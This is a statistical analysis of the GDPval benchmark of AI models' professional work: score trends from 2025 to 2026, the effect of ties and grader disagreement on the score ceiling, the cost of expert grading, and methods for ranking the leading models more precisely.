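The models differed most in how well they followed instructions. Gemini and Grok often left out files promised in their responses or used the wrong format. In the stage plot task, an example would be describing the plot in text without making the PDF. Factual errors were less common and varied little between models.

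These faults explain only a minority of Claude's losses. Together they account for at most 15% of its comparisons, but it lost 52%. Some of the other losses may have had reasons too vague to classify. In others, the model may have made no clear mistake but the human's work was better, which a rubric could easily miss.

The account of these faults changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and the other three models mainly because they didn't follow instructions. The conference version dropped this contrast and added the detailed figures behind the table above, in which GPT-5 has more trouble with instructions than with formatting. The poster still attributes GPT-5's losses mainly to formatting. The conference version also corrected the share of tasks in which the best model matched or beat experts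 from "just over half" to "just under half", which fits the score of 47.6%.

Claude had the highest win rate on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led but no model did well. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that graders may prefer work with a neat layout even when the content is no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. It also notes that PDFs, Excel files and "other" formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables, so good formatting could have a large effect on the overall score. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. Models may have done worse on them because the work was harder.

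Models won most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The longest tasks therefore left the most room for improvement, which helps a benchmark continue to distinguish between models. But only about 55 of the 220 public tasks take 10 hours or more.

### How bad was a loss?

A model can lose a comparison even when a client would happily accept its work. To find out how often this happened, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts in the same occupation rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating, at roughly 48%, was "acceptable but subpar".

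In the remaining 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The team re-examined only GPT-5's losses, and a second look at its wins would probably have reversed some of those too, so this doesn't necessarily mean its true win rate was much higher.

These ratings show why a win-or-tie rate is a poor measure of whether work is usable. Most of GPT-5's losing deliverables were either good enough to use or, in the second expert's view, better than the human's, so GPT-5 might produce an acceptable stage plot more often than it wins or ties. The rate also counts catastrophic failures the same as any other loss, so a company that can't risk a dangerous mistake needs to know separately how often they occur.

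### Changing the instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much a model's score depends on its instructions. Many of GPT-5's formatting errors were obvious to anyone who opened the file, so the team wrote a general prompt with instructions to turn each document or slide into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any problems before submitting. They also banned a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers.

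Before this change, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Afterward, the black squares disappeared and the PowerPoint figure fell to 64%. GPT-5 also inspected images of its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%.

The team credits the prompt with raising GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. But they also let the model download material from the web and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase. In a separate experiment, longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points and o3's by up to 4.3.

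Gains of this size make it harder to compare models. If one company's model runs with a carefully written prompt and another's doesn't, a 5-point lead may come from the prompt. A benchmark can rank the models themselves only if they all run with comparable settings or each runs with the settings that suit it best.

The team also tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the work or how to format the result. A shortened stage plot request might not mention the landscape layout or the order in which to number the speakers. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled to work out the missing context.

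This suggests that GDPval's clear instructions make its tasks easier than the same work would be in an office. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its scores aren't comparable with the main results. The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-5. If the team reused the original deliverables, GPT-5's work was compared with work by the experts who wrote the tasks and had information that GPT-5 lacked. In a real job it could have asked for that information, but GDPval doesn't allow follow-up questions.

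### The claim that GDPval has no upper limit

Patwardhan and colleagues list having no "upper limit" as one of GDPval's advantages. They argue that other metrics could saturate quickly, but that evaluation by win rate can continue because OpenAI could replace the human deliverables with work from increasingly strong models.

The claim depends on replacing the human deliverables. If they stay the same, the win-or-tie rate will saturate near 100% like any other percentage score. The best score had already reached about 74% by the time of the conference poster.

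A stronger opponent could widen the gap between top models' scores. Suppose one model beats the human experts in 95% of comparisons and another in 98%. If there are no ties and the logistic curve from item response theory also describes these contests, the models would win about 38% and 62% of comparisons against an opponent halfway between them in ability. The gap in scores would grow from 3 points to about 24, although the difference in ability is the same. This only works if graders can still tell which of two excellent deliverables is better.

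## Why GDPval scores rose and then bunched together

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 five models had scores between 80% and 85%, close enough that chance could explain their order. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without reporting a win-or-tie rate for either.

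### From 48% to 85% in seven months

The scores after the first round come from three launch announcements: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
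| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's Pro models take longer to answer than its standard ones. Patwardhan and colleagues listed a win rate of only 12.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

GDPval scores rose in jumps. GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex then scored the same as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher.

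Some of these gains may come from the set-up. GPT-5.2 had tools that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. In the first round, more reasoning had raised GPT-5's score by up to 6 points. The grading may have changed too. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, points out that OpenAI hasn't said how many experts judged each of the later models.

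GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. Score gains were bound to shrink, because each gain in ability adds fewer points as a score nears 100%. On the logistic curve from item response theory, the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was worth 0.70 units of ability and took about 12 weeks. Another seven weeks at that pace would have brought the score to about 88%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, three points lower, but the standard error of that score on 220 tasks is 2.4 points. The scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that progress slowed in the spring of 2026.

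Later scores don't settle the question either. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported an Elo rating instead of a win-or-tie rate. The rating came from GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that Artificial Analysis runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points, GPT-5.5 had 1,494 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,760. Those ratings can't be converted into win-or-tie rates, because GDPval-AA compares models with one another and not with the human deliverables.

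OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, has neither kind of score. Its table of professional tests includes automation, computer-aided design, web research and string quartet transcription. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving GDPval out. The same announcement reports Astra's scores on three tests that OpenAI describes as saturated, so the company doesn't drop a score just because a test has become too easy. EconoTimes noted the missing score in October 2026 and concluded that the published results don't establish how well Astra does across the occupations GDPval covers.

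### How much of the rise was ties

A win-or-tie rate of 71% could mean that a model usually beats the experts, or that it often ties with them and seldom beats them. OpenAI published enough detail in December 2025 to distinguish between these two cases.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
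| Win-or-tie rate | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

More than half of the 32-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties, which grew by 17.8 points while wins grew by 14.3. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as its first model to perform at or above the level of human experts, and the results still support that claim. The score counts both wins and ties, so with 21% ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would score about 61%. GPT-5.2 scored well above that and won far more often than it lost.

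GPT-5.2 had six times as many ties with the experts as GPT-5, which is odd because the two models were about equally far from an even match with them. Excluding ties, GPT-5 won 37% of comparisons and GPT-5.2 won 63%. If ties depended only on how evenly matched a model was with the experts, the two models should have had similar numbers of ties.

GPT-5.2 may have tied more often because it made fewer of the glaring formatting errors that had decided many of GPT-5's comparisons. OpenAI may also have changed how it asked graders about ties. If GPT-5.2 had tied only as often as GPT-5 and still won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, it would have scored about 64%, so nearly 7 points of its score depend on the extra ties.

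OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the "no ties" score. Counting each tie as half a win gives 37%, 60% and 67%, which are close to OpenAI's figures. Graders would produce much the same numbers if they had to pick a winner in every comparison and split their near-ties about evenly.

Counting ties with wins also hides differences between models, because the win-or-tie rate doesn't change when a model goes from matching the expert to beating the expert. GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate was 10.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its win-or-tie rate was only 3.2 points higher, because most of its extra wins replaced ties.

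Even people at Epoch AI disagree about which of the two measures to use. The organization republishes results from GDPval's public leaderboard, showing the share of outright wins by default and wins plus ties as an option. Brand and Burnham consider wins plus ties more informative, since some tasks may leave a model little room to do better than the human. But once the best models win or tie four times out of five, they may differ mostly in how often they win. OpenAI didn't separate wins from ties in its announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the top five models could differ more than their scores suggest.

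### What the saturation index makes of the top five

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the standard error of that gap. This report applies their formula to the five best scores in the GPT-5.5 announcement, which neither they nor OpenAI did. The top score is 84.9% and the fifth is 80.3%, a gap of 4.6 points. OpenAI's launch announcements don't give the number of tasks, so the calculation assumes the 220 public tasks from the first round.

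| | Default index (√*n*) | Full test size |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks | 15 | 220 |
| Standard error of the gap | 13.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Normalized range, *R* | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| Saturation index | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Gap needed for *R* = 1.96 | about 27 points | about 7 points |

The default version puts GDPval at the very top of the "high" bin, while the version that uses the full test size puts it in the "low" bin. But both values of *R* are below 1.96, so in both versions chance could explain the whole gap between first and fifth place. The versions differ on how much worse a model would have to be before GDPval could detect it.

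Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.6 points below GPT-5.5. With the default version's reduced test size, it still counts as statistically tied with the leader (*R* = 1.15), but with the full test size it is clearly behind (*R* = 4.4). The second result is more believable because Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size partly to account for developers running the same benchmark in different ways, which matters less when one company reports all the scores together. In April 2026, GDPval could therefore probably still distinguish a leading model from one 18 points behind, but it couldn't rank the leaders.

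The full-size figure assumes that each task is a single success or failure and that the two models' results are independent. Repeating attempts, using several graders and comparing the models task by task could all make the estimate of the gap more precise. If OpenAI had graded all 1,320 tasks, the first and fifth models would be about three standard errors apart, and the index would be close to zero.

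Four of the five models come from OpenAI, and two of those are Pro versions of the other two. Related models may score alike because they have similar abilities, so their close scores are weaker evidence of a problem with the test than close scores from five unrelated models would be.

The Pro models' scores do give some reason to suspect the test. In December GPT-5.2 Pro scored 3.2 points higher than the standard version, but in the spring GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1 point lower than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5. Chance could explain both reversals, but the Pro models' extra effort still raised scores on other tests in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 90.1% to 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and by 39.6% to 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

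Extra effort may not help much with office work. On OpenAI's internal investment-banking tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro matched GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro did worse than GPT-5.4. Alternatively, the Pro models may have produced better work that GDPval's grading didn't reward.

### What could keep a perfect model below 100%

The bunching at the top counts as saturation if 85% is close to the highest score a model could get in practice, and only as stagnation if it isn't.

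In principle, scores can reach 100%. At 85%, each task provides about half the information it would at 50%, because the logistic curve relating ability to score is flatter there. That loss isn't enough to explain why the leaders are so hard to separate. If stronger human deliverables brought the five models' scores down to around 50%, the 4.6-point gap between first and fifth would widen to about 8 points, which is still only 1.7 standard errors on 220 tasks. Taken at face value, the scores indicate that the models are close in ability, so using stronger human deliverables would make them only a little easier to separate.

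The tasks also limit scores, since some human deliverables may be nearly as good as the task allows. In one task that Brand and Burnham summarize, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that follows World Health Organization standards. If the expert's quote has the right prices and meets the standards, a model can match it but can hardly beat it.

Counting ties as successes solves this problem only if graders call equal pairs ties, and they may often pick whichever looks slightly better instead. If they called 21% of equal pairs ties, as they did with GPT-5.2's work overall, and split the rest evenly, a flawless model would score about 61% on the tasks that produce such pairs. If one task in five were of this kind, and the model beat the human on all the others, its total would be about 92%. Nobody has measured how many GDPval tasks are of this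 kind, so the 92% only illustrates how large the effect could be.

Unclear requests, which make up about 8% of the public tasks, have a similar effect. The expert who wrote such a task knew what they wanted, but a model has to guess. If an otherwise perfect model lost half of the comparisons on these tasks, it would score 96%.

Tasks can also become outdated. Brand and Burnham estimate that more than half of GDPval's tasks are research-based and rely on the live web. They ran an automatic test of the links in all the public tasks and found problems in two. They expect that number to grow. Their test could also miss pages that still load but no longer contain the information a task needs. The effect is small for now, since two impossible tasks out of 220 would lower the highest possible score by less than a point.

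They also found that about 5% of the tasks are written from the standpoint of a date that has now passed. One calls for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened than it was for the expert. Hindsight therefore raises scores and makes older and newer results harder to compare. But even if GPT-5 had lost 61% of its comparisons on these 11 or so tasks and a later model won all of them through hindsight alone, the later model would gain only about 3 points. The energy task would contribute even less to the rise in scores, because the first half of 2025 was already over when OpenAI tested the first group of models.

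These faults don't make GDPval useless, and Brand and Burnham expect its scores to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice. Their larger complaint is that the tasks are too tidy, with no cluttered file system to search and no company policy to keep in mind. In February 2026 they compared GDPval with two other tests of paid work. The best model passed 4% of the tasks on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. On APEX-Agents, where the relevant files are mixed in with irrelevant ones, the best model passed 30%. GDPval's top score was 74%, so it was already the closest of the three to saturation.

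### How disagreement between graders lowers the ceiling

Even with flawless tasks, a perfect model would lose some comparisons because graders disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often two experts gave the same verdict on the same work, with full credit for identical verdicts, half credit if only one expert called a tie, and none for opposite verdicts. Agreement averaged 71%.

A simple model shows what this does to scores. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair is truly better, that graders can't call a tie, and that each grader picks the worse one with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two graders then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

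agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

For an agreement of 0.71, *e* is about 0.18. Each grader would be wrong a little more than one time in six.

Now suppose that a model's work is truly better than the human's on a share *t* of the tasks. It wins when the grader is right about those tasks, and also when the grader is wrong about the others:

score = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*t*

A model that is better on every task has *t* = 1 and scores 1 − *e*, or about 82%, while a model that is worse on every task still scores 18%. Because this range is narrower, every gap between models shrinks to 1 − 2*e*, or about 65%, of its true size. A true lead of 10 points appears as 6.5 points, and an evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many tasks to distinguish it from chance equally well.

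| Share of tasks on which the model is truly better | Expected score, one grader per comparison | Expected score, majority of three graders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 100% | 82% | 92% |

Averaging the verdicts of more graders doesn't raise the 82% ceiling. An average of nine verdicts is less noisy than a single verdict, but each grader still errs 18% of the time, so the average settles at 82%.

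A majority vote, by contrast, corrects some errors before they enter the score. With three graders, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 8%. The ceiling then rises to about 92%, and gaps between models shrink by only a sixth. With five graders, the ceiling would be about 96%. OpenAI already collected three verdicts on each deliverable in the first round, so it could calculate the three-grader score at no extra cost, but the result wouldn't be comparable with its published win-or-tie rates.

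This simple model is an illustration and can't be exactly right, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 82%, which the model allows only by luck. Without ties, an expected score of 84.9% would require graders to agree at least 74% of the time, even if GPT-5.5 had produced the better work on every task.

Ties are one reason for the mismatch, because a grader who wrongly calls a tie still gives the model a success. If half of all errors were mistaken ties, the ceiling would be about 88% with the same 71% agreement. This could matter a lot for GPT-5.2, though it would have mattered little in the first round because GPT-5 tied only 3% of the time.

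Agreement also depends on how different the two deliverables are, so a single error rate doesn't fit every comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a human's. Graders should also agree more often once a model is far better than the human, so the ceiling would rise as models improve. But they would agree less than 71% of the time when the two deliverables are nearly equal in quality. The published figure comes from the models of 2025, most of which usually lost to the experts, so it may be too high or too low for the top models of 2026.

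When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at GPT-5's losses, the experts preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. That is about the rate we would expect if graders agree 71% of the time. Two graders would then disagree on 29% of comparisons, and in half of those, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first would prefer the human's work and the second the model's. GPT-5 lost roughly 63% of its comparisons by the "no ties" score, and 14.5% is about 23% of 63%. The match suggests that the 71% figure is about right for GPT-5, though it doesn't show that the disagreement comes from mistakes.

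Some of the bunching may come from differences in taste. Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders which deliverable better fulfilled the request, given its reference files, and two competent experts can disagree about that. One client may want a short memo and another a thorough one. In that case, a score of 82% would mean that about 82% of qualified judges prefer the model's work to the expert's, and the other 18% aren't mistaken. This is close to what Majumdar means by a reliability ceiling.

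If graders make independent mistakes, a majority vote brings the score closer to the truth. If they have different tastes, it only hides the minority's preference. If they share a weakness, such as being impressed by a polished layout, it makes that weakness count for more. Brand and Burnham raise this last concern about GDPval, because little is known about what OpenAI did to get its experts to look past the surface and judge the work as a paying customer would.

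## What expert grading costs, and how much precision it buys

More tasks, or more grades for each task, would make it easier to tell apart the leading models on GDPval. But professionals have to do the grading, so the benchmark's precision depends partly on how many hours of their time someone will pay for.

### Almost two hours for one judgment

Patwardhan and colleagues timed their graders with task-monitoring software. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Doing the task took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, so grading took about 27% as long.

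The $86 is probably too low. The team multiplied the grading time by each occupation's median wage, which works out at about $47 an hour. They acknowledge that their highly experienced experts would probably cost more on the open market. The figure also leaves out the cost of finding, screening and training graders.

The 109-minute figure may be too high because it covers only each expert's first look at a task. An expert who has already read the request, the reference files and the human deliverable has less to read the next time, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get faster with practice. For comparisons in general, they report only an average of "over an hour."

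Slow reviews also limit how much time AI can save in ordinary work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies GDPval's figures to an expert who reviews every draft a model produces. Even if the model finished instantly and every draft were good enough, the work would go at most 3.7 times faster, because reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes and doing the task without AI takes 404.

### The bill for one model

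The first round had 1,980 comparisons per model (three attempts at each of 220 tasks, with three graders per attempt). At 109 minutes and $86 per comparison, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The nine comparisons for each task would take 16 hours, more than twice the time an expert needs to do the task.

Running the model costs almost nothing by comparison. By the paper's figures, GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per deliverable, or roughly $500 for all 660.

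The $170,000 is an estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published what it spent. The true figure could be much lower because graders ranked "two or more" deliverables at once. Suppose half of the 109 minutes goes to reading the request, the reference files and the human deliverable, and the other half to the model's deliverable. An expert who ranks four models' deliverables in one sitting then needs about 273 minutes instead of 436, or 68 minutes per comparison. Grading each model would take about 2,250 hours and cost about $106,000. If the 109 minutes already covers several deliverables, the cost per comparison is lower still.

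Building the benchmark was also expensive, but OpenAI only had to do it once, while grading costs recur with every new model. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that reviewing the 1,320 tasks during their creation cost about $566,000. The estimate assumes five reviews per task and uses the 109-minute grading time for each review, although checking a task is a different job from grading a deliverable. The paper calls the estimate a likely lower bound because it leaves out the time experts spent writing the tasks. At $170,000 per model, grading four models would cost more than those reviews did.

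### How many tasks it takes to see a 2-point gap

If a model scores 85% (close to GPT-5.5's score) on 220 tasks judged once each, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4.7 points. Its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%, a range that includes all five leading scores from April 2026.

Comparing two models takes more data. Planning a comparison also means choosing its power, which is the probability that the test will detect a real gap of a given size. The usual choice is 80%. If each model gets its own separate set of tasks, the number of tasks per model is

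*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Distinguishing true scores of 85% and 83% would take about 5,300 tasks per model, four times as many as in the full GDPval set and 24 times as many as in the public one. With one grade per task, grading both models would cost about $910,000.

With 220 tasks per model, the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power would be about 10 points, compared with 4 points if all 1,320 were used.

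Ranking a whole leaderboard is even harder, because five models make ten pairs, and testing every pair at the usual threshold makes at least one false positive much more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more pairs. At the correction's strictest step, detecting the same 2-point gap would take about 8,900 tasks per model.

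### Why nine grades of one task aren't worth nine tasks

The 1,980 comparisons give much less precision than 1,980 comparisons on separate tasks would, because they come in groups of nine on the same task. A model that is bad at drawing diagrams will probably lose most of its nine comparisons on the stage plot task, and the ninth loss adds little information to the first eight.

Statisticians call groups of related questions clusters, and ignoring them makes a score look more precise than it is. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

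For GDPval, the chance error in a score has three sources: which tasks are in the test, how well the model happened to do on each attempt, and which experts graded it. With three attempts and three graders per attempt,

variance of the score = (*V*\_task + *V*\_attempt / 3 + *V*\_grader / 9) / 220

We can roughly estimate these parts for GPT-5 from the published figures if we ignore its few ties. Pairs of experts disagreed about 29% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the grader variance is half of that, or 0.145. The total variance of one verdict at GPT-5's score of 39% is 0.39 × 0.61, or 0.238. That leaves 0.093 for tasks and attempts combined. The paper doesn't report the split, so the table shows both extremes.

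| How experts grade GPT-5 | Comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one grade each | 220 | ±6.4 points |
| 220 tasks, nine grades each, remainder all from tasks | 1,980 | ±4.4 points |
| 220 tasks, nine grades each, remainder all from attempts | 1,980 | ±2.9 points |
| 1,320 tasks, one grade each | 1,320 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,980 tasks, one grade each | 1,980 | ±2.1 points |

Grading each task nine times does make the score more precise, but only about as precise as single grades on 480 to 1,110 separate tasks would. Grading each of the 1,320 tasks once would have given a more precise score for two-thirds of the money.

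### More tasks, more attempts or more graders

Adding tasks reduces all three kinds of error, as long as new tasks come with new attempts and new grades. Adding attempts at the same tasks reduces the error from chance variation in the model's output, and usually the error from grader disagreement too, because the extra attempts are also graded. Adding graders to the same attempt reduces only the error from grader disagreement. Neither extra attempts nor extra graders can make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

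Miller gives an example of how quickly the benefit of extra attempts shrinks. Suppose a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, and answers are graded against a key. A second attempt cuts the variance by a third. Four attempts cut it by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

But OpenAI needed repeated grades to measure how often experts disagree. Repeated grades also allow a majority vote, which raises the ceiling that grading mistakes create. Grading more tasks once each would make the score more precise but wouldn't raise that ceiling.

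New tasks also cost money if they don't exist yet. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the most economical number of grades per task:

grades per task = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a grade) × (*V*\_grader / *V*\_task)]

A new GDPval task might cost about $820: $429 for reviews, from the outside estimate above, and $391 for doing the task, the average task value in the full set. If we use the GPT-5 figures and attribute the whole remainder to tasks, the formula gives about four grades per task for a test that only one model will take. It gives one or two if seven models share the cost of each task. Grading each model's work on the same task many times therefore makes less sense when a benchmark has more models to rank.

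*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached a different answer using simulations modeled on seven real datasets. With the total number of ratings fixed, using as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons more reproducible than using fewer. However, the paper considers several metrics, while the calculation above applies to a plain average like the win-or-tie rate. Collecting 100 grades for one GDPval task would also cost $8,600.

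Graders also create clusters. Each occupation needs its own experts, since a nurse can't judge a stage plot, and a strict grader may mark down a model on several of the occupation's five public tasks. If this made results within an occupation correlate at 0.1, the interval would be 18% wider. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated a similar setup, with separate groups of raters for separate batches of items. Differences between the groups added variance, and reliable comparisons required a larger budget.

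If a grader consistently prefers one model's style, that preference affects every task they grade, so the resulting error shrinks with more graders but not with more tasks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) separated this effect from others in 350,000 judgments by AI models. When a single judge scored responses to MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, from 0 to 5, no number of prompts was enough to reach the usual standard of reliability, measured against a nine-judge panel. When the judges instead chose the better of two responses, the effect nearly vanished and one judge was enough. GDPval also uses pairwise comparisons, which is encouraging, but its human professionals may not have the same preferences as AI judges.

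### Judging models on the same tasks

The figure of 5,300 tasks per model applies when each model gets different tasks. GDPval gives every model the same tasks, so evaluators can use the task-by-task comparison that Miller recommends. The stronger the correlation between two models' results, the fewer tasks this comparison needs.

| Correlation between the models' results | Tasks needed to detect 85% against 83% | Grading cost for both models |
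|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate tasks) | 5,300 | $910,000 |
| 0.39 | 3,200 | $550,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | $450,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,600 | $270,000 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing their results question by question typically cuts the variance of the gap between their scores by about half, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The gains were larger when each model also answered every question many times. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant gap fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing alone, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and repeated answers.

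All of Wang's data came from tests with checkable answers, where running a model again takes only computing time. In GDPval, an expert has to grade every extra attempt. Disagreement between experts also weakens the correlation between verdicts on two models. In the GPT-5 estimate, graders account for about 61% of the variance in a single verdict. If different experts judge the two models, the verdicts can't share that variance, so the correlation for models like GPT-5 can't exceed about 0.39.

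Having the same expert rank both models' work should make the comparison more precise, because a demanding expert is demanding toward both models. The expert also has to read the request and reference files only once. But OpenAI publishes only each model's overall score in its launch announcements, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly the models' results correlate or make this more precise comparison.

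### Choosing which tasks to grade

If two models both beat the human on a task, or both lose, the task adds nothing to the gap between their scores. Suppose the models get different verdicts on 10% of tasks, with one ahead on 6% of all tasks and the other on 4%. The whole 2-point lead then comes from those tasks. Evaluators would save most of the grading budget if they could identify them in advance.

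In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested ways to predict which items are worth grading. Using existing human grades of machine translations and summaries, they measured how many grades each method needed to rank the models as accurately as a random selection of items did. One method scored every model's output with an automatic metric and chose the items whose ranking of the models best matched the overall ranking. It needed 71% as many human grades as random selection for both translations and summaries. Another method chose the items on which the models' outputs differed most, and needed 77% as many grades for translations and 89% for summaries.

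If the 71% carried over to GDPval, it would cut the $170,000 bill by about $49,000. These savings come from translations that people graded, but graders took only between under 10 seconds and a little over 3 minutes on each translation in a comparable dataset. Nobody has shown the same savings on work that takes an expert an hour or more to judge. The method also needs a good automatic metric. Simple metrics that count matching words did no better than random selection, and GDPval's spreadsheets and slide decks are harder to score automatically than a translated sentence.

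Grading only the items that seem hardest could cost more than expected, because hard items in the translation data also tended to take longer to grade. If evaluators choose tasks because a particular model did badly on them, they also put that model at a disadvantage. Even a fair selection changes what the score means. A model that wins 60% of comparisons on tasks chosen to separate the leaders might win 85% on the whole set, so the 60% is useful for ranking models but doesn't estimate how often they match professionals across the whole set.

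### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test uses item response theory to choose each task based on the model's results so far. Evaluators first use earlier models' results to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones). They then give a new model one task, update their estimate of its ability, and choose the remaining task that would be most informative at that ability. They repeat this for a fixed number of tasks or until the estimate is precise enough.

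Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They tested it on six models at many stages of training, and compared it with choosing questions at random. On MMLU, it gave more stable scores that better predicted results on another benchmark, while using a fiftieth as many questions. It also selected fewer mislabeled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100, against 0.75 for random selection. The advantage was largest for short tests. With 500 questions, the adaptive method predicted models' ranks only slightly better than random selection.

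Studies of longer tasks have found smaller but still useful savings. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to estimate full scores from 25 tasks. The estimates were off by an average of 3.2 points when the tasks were chosen adaptively, and by 4.8 points when they were chosen at random and scored with the same statistical model. Using the plain percentage correct on the random tasks gave an error of 7.0 points. The drop from 7.0 to 4.8 came from better scoring, which doesn't require choosing tasks adaptively. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, reached a target level of error with 140 adaptively chosen tasks, compared with 181 random ones, a saving of 23%.

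Hofmann and colleagues' experiments used answer keys for grading, and Bulut's used test programs. An expert-graded test would be much harder to run adaptively, partly because each choice of task has to wait for the previous verdict. Fifty verdicts at 109 minutes each would take 91 hours in sequence. Zouhar and colleagues note that organizers usually collect human grades all at once. A short fixed test may therefore suit GDPval better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes one way to build such a test, which uses earlier results to pick tasks that are informative across the whole range of models.

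Both approaches need many earlier results. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models to estimate the difficulty of their questions, and Bulut cites a warning that 30 models are too few for good estimates. OpenAI's paper and launch announcements give GDPval scores for about 16 models. Even with one grade per task, having experts judge 30 models on the 220 public tasks would cost about $570,000, and judging 102 models would cost $1.9 million. The verdicts are also noisy. A model may have lost on an easy task because it made a bad attempt or had an unusual grader, and Wang warns that such noise makes it hard to judge individual questions reliably.

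GDPval also has few tasks to choose from. Selecting only tasks that today's leading models win about half the time could roughly halve the grading, but only if the public set contains enough of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks of long tasks often have only dozens or hundreds of them, which leaves much less to cut than in a large question bank.

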